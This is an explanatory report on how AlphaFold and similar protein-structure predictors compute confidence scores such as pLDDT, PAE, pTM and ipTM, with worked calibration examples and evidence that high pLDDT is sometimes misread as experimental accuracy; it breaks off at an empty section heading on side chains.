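# Whether experts correctly read the confidence that AI scientific tools report about themselves

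## Predicted protein structures and what it means to read a confidence score correctly

Many AI tools for science report a numerical estimate of how accurate each answer is. The best-documented case is protein structure prediction, which computes a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, outputs confidence scores with every structure it predicts, and biologists use those scores to decide which parts of a structure to believe and which experiments to run. They make some mistakes because the scores are inaccurate, and others because they use accurate scores to judge something the scores don't measure.

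### Proteins and the experiments that reveal their shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred, each called a residue. Every residue adds a link to the chain's repeating backbone and carries a side chain, which differs among the twenty common kinds. Most chains fold up in the cell, and a stretch that folds into its own compact unit is called a domain. A protein may have several domains with flexible linkers between them, and proteins often work bound to one another in complexes. In practice, a protein structure is a file that gives the position of each atom in ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long). Biologists want these files because a protein's shape governs what it does and which drugs fit into its pockets.

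X-ray crystallography has produced most of the known structures. The experimenter purifies the protein, grows a crystal of it and fires X-rays at the crystal, which scatters them into a pattern of spots. The experimenter then estimates each wave's phase, which the detector cannot record, uses the phases and the spots to compute a map of where the electrons are, and builds an atomic model into the map. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), the experimenter freezes many thousands of copies of the molecule in a thin layer of ice, images them from different angles and combines the images by computer into a similar map. Nuclear magnetic resonance uses radio waves in a strong magnetic field to find which atoms lie close together in a protein in solution. The experimenter then searches for shapes that fit all those constraints and usually publishes a set of them.

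Experimental data alone are seldom enough to build a protein model from scratch, according to *Methods for Determining Structure*, a guide from RCSB PDB, the American data centre of the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the world archive of experimental structures. Scientists also use the known sequence and the usual bond lengths and angles, so the structures in the archive are a "balanced mixture of experimental observation and knowledge-based modeling". Parts of the chain that move are blurred in a crystallographic map and often missing from it. Anyone who checks a prediction against experiment is therefore comparing it with another model, which has gaps and is better supported by data in some regions than in others.

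### What AlphaFold does and how many predictions are public

Experiments are also slow, because finding conditions that make a protein crystallize takes a lot of trial and error. Varadi, Anyango and colleagues (2021), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, reported almost 220 million known protein sequences but just over 180,000 experimental structures, which covered some 55,000 distinct proteins. The PDB began in 1971 with seven structures and now holds more than 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*, an article on the archive's support system.

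Researchers have tried for decades to compute the missing structures. Since 1994 they have tested their methods in CASP, a recurring blind trial whose entrants predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review from AlphaFold's developer, Google DeepMind, reports that entries rarely came near experimental quality until the 2020 round, when AlphaFold 2 did so on most targets. AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence and gathers related sequences from other organisms. Positions that have changed together over evolution often touch in the folded chain, and a neural network trained on structures in the PDB uses these patterns to predict coordinates.

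The predicted coordinates come with confidence scores. pLDDT estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how accurately each residue's immediate surroundings are predicted. Predicted aligned error (PAE) applies to pairs of residues. It is the expected error in one residue's position, in ångströms, when the prediction is aligned on the other, so lower is better.

In 2021, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) opened a free database of about 360,000 predicted protein structures from 21 organisms. Version 6 held 241,070,489, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. By September 2026, the home page of EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* listed over 260 million, roughly a thousand for every experimental structure in the PDB. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, describe a separate atlas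 of 1.1 billion structures that researchers at the Biohub institute in California made with their own model, ESMFold2.

Researchers will check only a small fraction of predicted protein structures by experiment. For the rest, confidence scores are the main indication of quality that users get. The scores sometimes also determine which predictions users see. In *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, Han, Tsenkov and colleagues predicted more than 31 million complexes and added the 1.8 million high-confidence ones, about 6%, to the database.

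### Who reads the scores

*RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research* (Biester, Zardecki and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60,000 structural biologists have deposited work in the PDB over nearly 55 years. A structural biologist who has a diffraction pattern or a cryo-EM map of a protein can test a predicted structure against that data. One test is molecular replacement, in which a crystallographer uses a model of similar shape to recover the phases missing from the diffraction data. It tends to work only when the model lies within about 1.5 ångströms of the real structure on average. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a trial on 215 recent crystal structures whose depositors had used harder methods, probably because molecular replacement had failed. With AlphaFold models, it succeeded for 208. In the other seven cases, the crystallographer would have learned from the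 data that something was wrong, regardless of the confidence scores.

The larger group consists of biologists who only use the models and whose expertise is outside structural biology. They include geneticists, cell biologists and medicinal chemists who are interested in a protein but have no crystal structure for it. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the database had about 4.5 million website users by late 2025. EMBL-EBI's official online course, *AlphaFold*, is for researchers who want to use predictions in their projects, and it treats undergraduate-level knowledge of structural biology as helpful but not required.

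Researchers who use a predicted structure without measuring the protein's shape can still test one of its consequences, as a team studying the protein midnolin did. AlphaFold-Multimer, the version of AlphaFold for complexes, had predicted that midnolin binds a particular strand of each partner protein. The team mutated or deleted that strand in several partners, and binding stopped. But such a test takes lab work, checks only one contact, and happens after the researcher has decided that the model is worth testing. Until then, the researcher relies mostly on the confidence score. A structural biologist who looks up a protein outside their own data is in the same position, so the difference depends less on profession than on whether someone has measurements of the shape in question.

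### Discrimination, calibration and interpretation

When a biologist complains that a confidence score was wrong, the problem may be one of three kinds. The score may have ranked a worse model above a better one, which is a failure of discrimination. Its values may have been too high or too low over many cases, which is a failure of calibration. Or the score may have been sound, but the biologist used it to draw a conclusion about something it doesn't measure. This is a failure of interpretation, and improving the score will not fix it.

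Discrimination concerns only whether scores put predictions in the right order. In one study that Kovalevskiy and colleagues review, Roney and Ovchinnikov had AlphaFold produce many models of the same protein from deliberately varied starting shapes, then ranked the models by a composite of its confidence outputs. The ranking agreed with the models' true accuracy at a mean Spearman coefficient of 0.925, where 1 means identical order. Halving every score would not change the coefficient. Good ranking is therefore enough for a researcher who only has to pick the best of several models, but deciding whether that model is good enough requires scores whose values correspond to actual accuracy.

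Calibration is agreement between those values and what happens. In the standard example, which Pavlovic (2025) repeats in *Understanding Model Calibration*, if a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that the idea doesn't apply to a single case. A prediction made with confidence 0.7 misses by 0.3 if it turns out right and by 0.7 if it turns out wrong, so only a collection of such predictions can be calibrated. One striking failure at high confidence, the kind of anecdote that circulates among users, is therefore weak evidence that a score is miscalibrated.

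pLDDT needs a slightly different definition, because it is an estimate of accuracy and not a probability. A pLDDT of 85 does not mean an 85% chance of being right. It is a forecast that the residue would get about 85 on an older measure, lDDT, which compares local distances in the model with those in the experimental structure. pLDDT is calibrated if residues with a forecast of 85 average about 85 when someone makes the comparison.

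### Ten invented predictions

Suppose a tool predicts ten folds and gives four of them a 0.95 probability of being right and the other six a probability of 0.85. Experiments then confirm the four and refute the six. The tool's discrimination is perfect, because every right prediction scored higher than every wrong one. But a reader who took the probabilities at face value would have expected about nine of the ten folds to be right, when only four were.

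The Brier score measures the damage as the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the stated probability, and yᵢ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0. Each of the four right folds contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and each of the six wrong ones contributes 0.85² = 0.7225. The sum is 4.345, and dividing by the ten predictions gives a Brier score of 0.4345. A tool that printed 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25.

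A standard decomposition, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives, separates the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between each stated value and the observed frequency at that value, averaged over all cases. Despite the name, a higher number is worse. Resolution is the spread of the observed frequencies around the overall frequency, and it is higher when the score sorts cases into groups with different outcomes. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency of right answers, here 0.4, and equals 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In the example, resolution is also 0.24, its maximum. The two cancel, so the whole Brier score of 0.4345 is miscalibration.

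Expected calibration error (ECE) leaves discrimination out. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the fraction right in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |fraction right − average confidence|

With bins 0.1 wide, the ECE in the example is 0.4 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.6 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.53. This figure depends on the choice of bins, a weakness that Pavlovic discusses at length. With bins 0.2 wide, the same ten predictions fall into one bin with an average confidence of 0.89, and the ECE drops to 0.49.

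Two other imaginary tools, facing the same ten proteins, make the contrast plainer.

| Score for the four right folds | Score for the six wrong folds | Ranking | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | perfect | 0.53 | 0.4345 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | none | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | perfect | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The tool that prints 0.40 every time has no calibration error at all and is useless for choosing which protein to work on. Its Brier score is still better than that of the tool with the perfect ranking. The Brier score can also err the other way and favour a miscalibrated model that ranks well over a better calibrated one that ranks moderately, a limitation that *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* gives as a reason to measure the two properties separately. The tool with 0.95 and 0.05 ranks the proteins just as the original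 one does. Someone who had enough past outcomes could turn the original into it by relabelling 0.85 as 0.05, whereas no relabelling would teach the constant 0.40 to tell one protein from another. (Its remaining ECE of 0.05 is the least it could be. Four cases cannot come out right 95% of the time.)

### A calibrated score and the wrong conclusion

Even well-calibrated confidence scores can be misread. Suppose a biologist has ten predictions, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.95, and plans an experiment that fails if any of them is wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A biologist who thinks the plan is 95% safe has mistaken the confidence in each prediction for the confidence in all ten together.

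High pLDDT values in all of a protein's domains need not mean confidence in their relative positions, according to EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, a page of the official course. pLDDT rates local surroundings, so a well-predicted domain gets a high value wherever the model places it. Varadi and colleagues present this as a purpose of the underlying measure, which gives accurate domains high values even when their arrangement is wrong. The course's companion page, EMBL-EBI's *PAE*, uses the human protein MDC1, which takes part in the response to DNA damage, as its warning example. Two of MDC1's domains sit close together in the AlphaFold model, but the PAE between them indicates that their relative positions are essentially random. They appear in a definite arrangement only because a coordinate file has to give every atom a position.

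The choice of score therefore depends on what the biologist wants to conclude. Biester and colleagues advise users to review pLDDT before they base a hypothesis on a computed model. pLDDT is the right score to check for a hypothesis about the fold of one domain, but it is not enough for one about a groove between two domains, even if the values are high and well calibrated.

A reader interprets a confidence score correctly if the score supports the conclusion they draw from it. High pLDDT within each domain of a protein like MDC1 supports the conclusion that each domain folds roughly as shown, but not that the two domains touch. Correctness depends on the inference rather than the outcome. A conclusion that rests properly on a calibrated 95% will still be false one time in twenty, and a biologist who infers contact from closeness on the screen may be right by chance. Under this definition,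 only reading too much into a score counts as misreading it. A researcher who distrusts an excellent model and spends a year solving the structure again has wasted the year, but has not misread the score in this sense.

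## How AlphaFold computes its confidence scores

The conclusions a confidence score supports depend on what AlphaFold's developers trained it to estimate. AlphaFold has no measurements of a protein's structure when it makes a prediction, so every score is an estimate of the prediction's error. During training, the network predicted structures that were already in the PDB, a program measured the error in each prediction, and the network learned to estimate that error. pLDDT, PAE, pTM and ipTM estimate different kinds of error.

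### From sequence to scores

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, an alignment of related sequences and, where they exist, the coordinates of a few similar proteins of known structure. The first stage of the network turns these inputs into a table that encodes how each pair of residues relates in space. The second stage starts with all residues at the same point and moves and rotates each one until the chain has a shape. AlphaFold then feeds its output back in and repeats the process several times to refine the structure.

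AlphaFold computes its confidence scores from the same internal numbers it uses to compute the coordinates. A small network takes the final numbers for each residue and outputs pLDDT. A separate calculation on the table of residue pairs gives the expected errors used to compute PAE and pTM. Neither step uses new evidence about the protein, so a misleading alignment of related sequences can distort both the predicted structure and its confidence scores.

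DeepMind trained AlphaFold on PDB structures released by the end of April 2018. It also used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and kept the predictions to which that network gave high confidence. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of the training examples from those predictions.

Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold's output as the structure most likely to appear in a PDB entry. Such entries often include molecules that aren't in AlphaFold's input. In one CASP target, AlphaFold accurately placed the side chains around a zinc ion, although it doesn't predict the ion itself. High confidence at that site means that the predicted structure should resemble the zinc-bound one.

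### pLDDT

The measure that pLDDT forecasts, lDDT, is short for local distance difference test. *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* explains the calculation for one residue. A program starts from the residue's alpha carbon, the backbone atom that carries the side chain, and finds every other alpha carbon within 15 Å of it in the experimental structure. For each of these neighbours, it compares the distance in the model with the distance in the experiment. It counts the share of distances that agree to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares:

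lDDT = 100 × (share within 0.5 Å + share within 1 Å + share within 2 Å + share within 4 Å) ÷ 4

Suppose a residue has 10 neighbours, and the model preserves 4 of the 10 distances at the strictest limit, 7 at the next, 9 at the next and all 10 at the loosest. The shares are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75, so the residue's lDDT is 75.

Quite different errors can produce the same score of 75. A residue with ten neighbours would score 75 if all ten distances were wrong by between 0.5 and 1 Å, because each would fail the strictest limit and pass the other three. The arrangement around that residue would be correct but slightly imprecise. A residue with twelve neighbours would also score 75 if nine distances were perfect and three were wrong by more than 4 Å, because a piece of chain beside it was in the wrong place.

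The list of neighbours used to calculate lDDT comes from the experimental structure, not the predicted one. If a predicted structure places two domains in contact when they are really 40 Å apart, the false contact adds no distances to the list and does not lower the residues' lDDT. Missing a real contact does lower the lDDT of the residues involved. This is why the domains of a protein like MDC1 can have high pLDDT even when the predicted structure places them side by side without good reason.

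AlphaFold 2's pLDDT also predicts accuracy only for alpha carbons. It does not directly measure the accuracy of the side chains, which line the pockets where drugs bind, and Jumper and colleagues note that the underlying measure does not penalize clashing atoms. The benchmark in *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* uses a stricter version of lDDT that covers all atoms except hydrogen, and it leaves out distances between atoms of the same residue.

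In training, a program computed the true lDDT of every residue, and the network had to forecast it as a distribution, with a probability for each of a series of bins between 0 and 100. pLDDT is the mean of that distribution. With five wide bins for simplicity (AlphaFold's are narrower), the network might give a residue a probability of 0.80 for the bin centred on 90, 0.15 for the one centred on 70 and 0.05 for the one centred on 50. Its pLDDT is then

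0.80 × 90 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.05 × 50 = 85

Biologists usually see only the mean of the distribution, which doesn't show its shape. A residue with all its probability in the bin centred on 70 has a pLDDT of 70. So does a residue with a probability of 0.75 for the bin centred on 90 and 0.25 for the one centred on 10. AlphaFold has probably predicted the second residue's surroundings very accurately, but it may have got them badly wrong.

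pLDDT is not a probability of being right, but it is a percentage of something. Each neighbour faces four distance limits, and a pLDDT of 90 is a forecast that the residue will pass about 90% of those tests.

Jumper and colleagues tested the forecasts on 10,795 chains from PDB entries newer than the training data. They averaged the scores over each chain and found a best-fitting line of lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17, so a chain with a pLDDT of 90 had an expected lDDT of 88.6. Individual chains scattered around the line, with a correlation of 0.76.

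Researchers have also interpreted pLDDT as measuring properties it was not trained to predict. *CONFIDE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) describes it as capturing a protein's "energetic stability", based on a hypothesis that AlphaFold 2 learned an approximate energy function from evolutionary data. The hypothesis may be true, but pLDDT's training target is purely geometric, and a predicted structure can closely match the crystal structure whether the protein is very stable or only just stable enough to crystallize.

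### PAE

PAE forecasts an error that lDDT mostly misses, the misplacement of one part of a protein relative to another. To measure the true error in training, a program lays the model over the experimental structure so that three backbone atoms of one residue, i, coincide. It then measures how far the alpha carbon of another residue, j, lies from its experimental position. The network forecasts this distance for every pair as probabilities over 64 bins, each half an ångström wide except the last, which takes everything above 31.5 Å. PAE is again the mean:

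PAEᵢⱼ = Σ (probability of bin × centre of bin)

The calculation treats every error in the last bin as 31.75 Å, so PAE cannot exceed that value. A PAE near this maximum means the position is off by at least about 30 Å, and the true error could be 100 Å.

The result is a square matrix with one row and one column per residue. Imagine a protein of 220 residues in which two rigid domains, A and B, hang on either end of a flexible linker. Its matrix would look roughly like this, with invented but typical values:

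| Model aligned on | Error in domain A (residues 1–100) | Error in linker (101–120) | Error in domain B (121–220) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 1–2 Å | rises from 2 to 20 Å | about 25 Å |
| Linker | about 20 Å | low only for close neighbours | about 20 Å |
| Domain B | about 25 Å | falls from 20 to 2 Å | 1–2 Å |

The low values in the top left and bottom right corners indicate that the network predicted the internal shape of each domain well. The other two corners show the expected error in how the two domains are arranged. Their 25 Å means that domain B could be almost anywhere within the linker's reach, so the gap or contact between the domains in the picture is not meaningful. If the linker were stiff and the network had predicted it well, all nine cells would have low values.

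Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale*, give a real example of each kind. Two proteins, listed in sequence databases as P54725 and Q5VSL9, both have confident individual domains, but only Q5VSL9 also has low PAE between its domains. Low PAE can also link parts of a chain that are far apart in the sequence. In Varadi and colleagues' example model of the protein Q93074, residues 1–500 and 1200–1700 have confident positions relative to each other, but the 700 residues in between do not.

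PAE is not symmetric, so the error for a pair of residues depends on which one the model is aligned on. Consider a residue in domain A and another 40 Å away, at the start of the linker next to the domain. If the model is aligned on the domain A residue, the linker residue's position may be off by only 3 Å, because it can't be far from the residue before it. But its orientation is uncertain. If the model is aligned on the linker residue instead, and that residue's orientation is wrong by 30 degrees, the domain A residue is displaced by about 21 Å. A biologist can therefore use the model to see where the linker starts, but shouldn't use the linker as a reference point for locating anything else.

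AlphaFold 2 was trained on stretches of at most 384 residues. In longer proteins, it has to estimate errors between residues that are farther apart in the sequence than any pair in its training examples. The test on newer PDB entries, which included chains of up to 1,400 residues, provides some evidence that these estimates are reliable, but it evaluated whole-chain summaries, not the estimates for individual pairs of residues.

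PAE can also help show whether a model places separate proteins correctly relative to each other. For one pair of proteins in the 2020 CASP round, only one of five models closely matched the experimental complex. The right model and a wrong one had nearly identical pLDDT values, but the PAE between the chains was clearly lower in the right one.

### pTM and ipTM

A matrix for 220 residues has 48,400 entries, which is too many for ranking models. pTM condenses it into one number, a forecast of the template modelling score (TM-score), an older measure of how well two whole structures match. The TM-score lays one structure over the other and gives each residue a credit between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the residue's error grows. AlphaFold applies the same rule to its forecast errors:

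pTM = max over i of (1/L) × Σⱼ E[1 / (1 + (eᵢⱼ/d₀)²)]

d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

L is the number of residues, eᵢⱼ is the error of residue j when the model is aligned on residue i, and E is the average over the network's probabilities for that error. AlphaFold computes the total for every alignment residue i and keeps the highest. The scale d₀, in ångströms, is the error at which a residue receives half the maximum score. It increases with length because errors between unrelated structures grow with their size, so a fixed scale would make their scores depend on size.

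For a protein of 200 residues, d₀ is about 5.3 Å, so a residue with an error of 5 Å contributes 1 / (1 + (5/5.3)²), or about 0.53. A residue with the same error would contribute only 0.17 in a protein of 50 residues, and 0.82 in one of 1,000. A large protein can therefore reach a pTM of 0.8 with much larger errors than a small one can.

A reader who recomputes pTM from published PAE values can get a lower number than AlphaFold reported, because AlphaFold converts each possible error to a credit before averaging. Suppose a residue in the 200-residue protein is equally likely to have an error of 1 Å or 30 Å. AlphaFold averages the credits for those two errors, 0.97 and 0.03, and gets 0.50. The residue's PAE is the average error, 15.5 Å, and putting that into the formula gives a credit of 0.10.

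DeepMind added pTM, the predicted TM-score, after the 2020 CASP round by training the finished networks further. On the same 10,795 chains, Jumper and colleagues found that the actual TM-score was about 0.98 × pTM + 0.07, with a correlation of 0.85. pTM therefore slightly underestimated the quality of middling models, since a pTM of 0.5 corresponded to a TM-score of about 0.56.

A biologist cannot tell from a middling pTM what is wrong with a prediction. In the protein with the flexible linker, the best alignment is on one of the domains. That domain contributes nearly its full share to the score and the other almost nothing, which gives a pTM of about 0.47. Each domain on its own is almost perfect, but a protein with moderate errors throughout could have the same score.

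ipTM, which arrived with AlphaFold-Multimer, leaves out the errors within each chain. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, give the formula in terms of PAE:

ipTM = max over i of (1/|Dᵢ|) × Σ over j in Dᵢ of 1 / (1 + (PAEᵢⱼ/d₀)²)

Dᵢ is the set of residues in all chains except the one that contains i, and |Dᵢ| is the number of residues in that set. Sagadinov and colleagues compute d₀ from |Dᵢ|, while AlphaFold's own code uses the total length of all the chains. Without the linker, A and B in the example are separate proteins of 100 residues each. If the PAE between them is still 25 Å, pTM with AlphaFold's d₀ is still about 0.48, because it includes residue pairs within each chain, where the PAE is low. ipTM is about 0.04, and it is the useful score for judging whether the model shows how the two proteins fit together.

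ipTM averages over entire chains, not only the residues that touch, despite the "interface" in its name. Long floppy tails can therefore lower it even when the contact is well predicted. A later score, ipSAE, tries to reduce this problem by counting only pairs with low PAE. Like pTM, ipTM predicts how similar the predicted structure is to the true one. Its values lie between 0 and 1, but Sagadinov and colleagues point out that they were not designed as probabilities that a complex is correct.

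### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 3 predicts complexes that can include DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs (ligands), so its scores had to cover these too. It divides a complex into tokens. EMBL-EBI's *How does AlphaFold 3 work?* gives the example of a 100-residue protein with a 20-atom ligand, which has 120 tokens, one for each residue and one for each ligand atom. PAE has a row and a column for each token, while pLDDT has a value for each atom, so a residue's backbone and side chain can get different pLDDT scores.

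AlphaFold 3 also changed the test behind pLDDT. According to *AlphaFold 3 Output*, a guide to the program's files, the test now considers only distances to polymers (proteins, DNA and RNA), and the radius for DNA and RNA is 30 Å instead of 15. A ligand atom's pLDDT therefore predicts how accurately the model places that atom relative to the protein, and doesn't directly measure the ligand's internal geometry. A ligand can be in the right pocket but have a group of atoms in mirror image. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) found handedness errors in 4.4% of predictions on a benchmark of protein–ligand complexes, even though they had penalized such errors when choosing among predictions. In one case, the top-ranked prediction for a bacterial enzyme contained the alpha form of a sugar acid, while the real complex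 has the beta form.

Training the confidence scores also became harder in AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 2 produced a complete structure at every training step, so the network could always learn from its error. AlphaFold 3 builds structures by diffusion, starting from random atom positions and removing the noise in many small steps. Training covers only one of those steps at a time, so there is no finished structure to measure. Abramson and colleagues therefore had the network generate a full structure during training in fewer, larger steps, which they call a mini-rollout. They compared it with the experimental structure and trained a separate confidence module on the errors. The module predicts pLDDT, PAE and a new matrix, the predicted distance error, which covers distances between tokens and needs no alignment.

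Diffusion makes the scores more important to the reader because it generates sharply defined local detail even where the network is uncertain about atom positions. Readers therefore can't judge a structure's accuracy by how clean it looks.

AlphaFold 3 normally generates several structures and puts the best first. Its ranking score is

0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM + 0.5 × disorder − 100 × clash

Disorder is the fraction of the structure that looks disordered, and clash is 1 if many atoms overlap and 0 otherwise. The disorder term raises the score of predictions that show floppy regions as disordered rather than as false helices. EMBL-EBI's *Interpreting results from AlphaFold Server* gives a sample output for a four-chain complex with ipTM and pTM both at 0.91, disorder at 0.18 and no clashes. Its ranking score is 0.91 plus a disorder bonus of 0.09, or 1.0. The score can go as high as 1.5, so 1.0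 does not mean certainty. EMBL-EBI advises using the score only to rank structures.

The same file shows how small chains distort the other scores. Two of its chains have a pTM of 0.82 and two have 0.03. A pTM that low is normal for chains of fewer than 20 tokens, because d₀ becomes so small that even an error of 1 Å brings the score close to zero. The two low-scoring chains are therefore probably small molecules rather than failed predictions. Each has an ipTM of 0.83 or 0.84 with either large chain but only 0.10 with the other small one, and the file lists its average over all three as 0.59. *AlphaFold 3 Output* treats an ipTM below 0.6 as a sign of a failed prediction. A biologist who looked only at the average might discard two molecules that the network had placed on the proteins with high confidence.

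One of AlphaFold 3's outputs is an actual probability, the predicted probability that two tokens lie within 8 Å of each other. The full results file gives this value for each pair of tokens. It applies only to that pair's contact, not to the arrangement of the complex.

### Scores in other predictors

Later tools have kept most of these terms. Boltz's *Core Concepts*, a guide to a predictor that handles the same range of molecules as AlphaFold 3, lists pLDDT, pTM and ipTM, with separate versions of ipTM for proteins and ligands. The tools differ more in the scores they use to rank their models. The documentation of *foldmetrics*, a software package that collects scores from many predictors, lists a "confidence score" for Boltz, an "aggregate score" for another predictor, Chai-1, and a "ranking confidence" for AlphaFold 2. A 0.8 on one of these scores is not comparable with a 0.8 on another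 unless someone has checked both against experiments. Even pLDDT has more than one scale. The PDB's data dictionary includes a version that runs from 0 to 1, on which AlphaFold's 90 would be 0.90.

The table lists the scores as AlphaFold reports them.

| Score | Range | Better | Scope | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pLDDT | 0 to 100 | higher | one residue (AlphaFold 2) or atom (AlphaFold 3) | How accurate are the distances to its surroundings? |
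| PAE | 0 to 31.75 Å | lower | a pair of residues or tokens | How far out of place is one if the model is aligned on the other? |
| pTM | 0 to 1 | higher | a whole structure or one chain | How closely does the overall shape match the true one? |
| ipTM | 0 to 1 | higher | a complex or a pair of chains | How accurately does the model place the chains relative to one another? |
| Contact probability (AlphaFold 3) | 0 to 1 | neither; higher means contact is more likely | a pair of tokens | How likely are the two to be within 8 Å of each other? |
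| Ranking score (AlphaFold 3) | −100 to 1.5 | higher | one of several models of the same complex | Which model should a user look at first? |

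## High pLDDT read as experimental accuracy

Biologists often take a pLDDT above 90 to mean that a predicted structure is as good as an experimental one. The methods section of *Computational modelling of the equine arteritis virus GP5/M Dimer* (Veit and Matczuk, 2026) says that such a score indicates accuracy "equivalent to structures determined by experiments" and allows researchers to study individual side chains. In comparisons with crystallographic data, AlphaFold usually places residues scoring above 90 very accurately, but it misplaces about one in ten by more than 2 Å. Errors that large are about twice as common as disagreements of the same size between two crystal structures of the same protein.

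### Where the cut-off of 90 comes from

DeepMind chose the cut-off with side chains in mind. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, call a prediction highly accurate when the backbone is good and the side chains frequently point the right way. They checked the angle of the first rotatable bond in each side chain, which largely decides where the rest of it goes. Above a pLDDT of 90, AlphaFold got this angle right for 80% of side chains in recent PDB structures. By DeepMind's own definition, then, one side chain in five could be wrong in the top band. (Above the lower cut-off, 70, the backbone is generally correct.)

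A residue can also have a high lDDT despite many small errors. It scores 90 if 40% of its local distances are wrong by between 0.5 and 1 Å and the rest are right to within 0.5 Å.

Jumper and colleagues described AlphaFold's accuracy as competitive with experimental structures "in a majority of cases". They were summarizing its overall results in the 2020 CASP round, not guaranteeing the accuracy of every high-scoring residue. EMBL-EBI's course is similarly qualified, describing backbone and side chains with pLDDT above 90 as "typically" accurate, while Veit and Matczuk's version has no qualification.

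Veit and Matczuk also describe their model in more detail than their own reading of pLDDT supports. They report that its membrane-spanning helices score between 70 and 90, a range in which they consider only the backbone reliable. Yet they describe bonds between particular side chains in those helices, including one between a glutamate in GP5 and an arginine in M. They note in support that the contacts appear in three AlphaFold 3 models and that the residues are conserved. But three models from the same network can contain the same mistake, and a residue may be conserved for some other reason.

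### Predictions compared with crystallographic maps

When a prediction differs from the structure in the PDB, either could be wrong. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, therefore compared both with the experimental data. They took crystal structures from a six-month period in 2021 and 2022 whose depositors had used a method typical of harder cases. For each one, they recalculated the electron density map from the diffraction data, starting from AlphaFold predictions and ignoring the deposited structure, so any bias in the maps should favour AlphaFold. They kept the 102 structures with the best results.

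The deposited structures fitted the maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56. Some predictions were excellent, such as the one for PDB entry 7waa, which differed from the deposited structure by only 0.5 Å overall. In entry 7s5L, AlphaFold gave residues 137 to 142 a pLDDT above 90, but the predicted backbone misses the density there, while the deposited structure follows it closely. Entry 7t26 is harder to judge. The prediction misses the map at two residues, but the density there is broken, so the chain probably takes several shapes and AlphaFold may have predicted one of them.

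Terwilliger and colleagues also superimposed each prediction on the deposited structure and measured the distance between matching alpha carbons. For comparison, they did the same with pairs of high-resolution crystal structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

| Residues compared | Share of the sample | Median error | Error over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
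| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal structures of the same protein | not applicable | 0.3 Å | 5% |

pLDDT discriminates well here, since both kinds of error grow at every step down (although the two lowest bands contain few residues). Terwilliger and Williams (2024), in *Using AlphaFold2 predictions for structure determination*, a set of workshop slides, teach crystallographers this table with the message that pLDDT identifies where errors are more likely. The data support that reading. They don't support treating the top band as free of errors.

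The median error in the top pLDDT band is 0.6 Å, less than half the length of a carbon-carbon bond. Repeat crystals agree to within 0.3 Å, but few biologists would care about the difference. The rare large errors are the problem. If errors in each direction followed a normal distribution, a median of 0.6 Å would leave almost none above 2 Å. The real distribution has a very long tail, so a biologist can't infer from the typical error how large the worst errors will be.

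pLDDT doesn't predict some of these large errors. Terwilliger and colleagues aligned whole chains, so a perfectly predicted domain in the wrong place counts as a long run of misplaced residues. To measure this effect, they bent each prediction smoothly towards the deposited structure, which removes large-scale distortion but keeps local differences. The median difference per structure fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å, compared with a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 Å for pairs of crystal structures. Much of AlphaFold's extra error is therefore long-range distortion. In 7s5L, however, the backbone is wrong over a short stretch, and pLDDT was too high.

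### Wrong side chains

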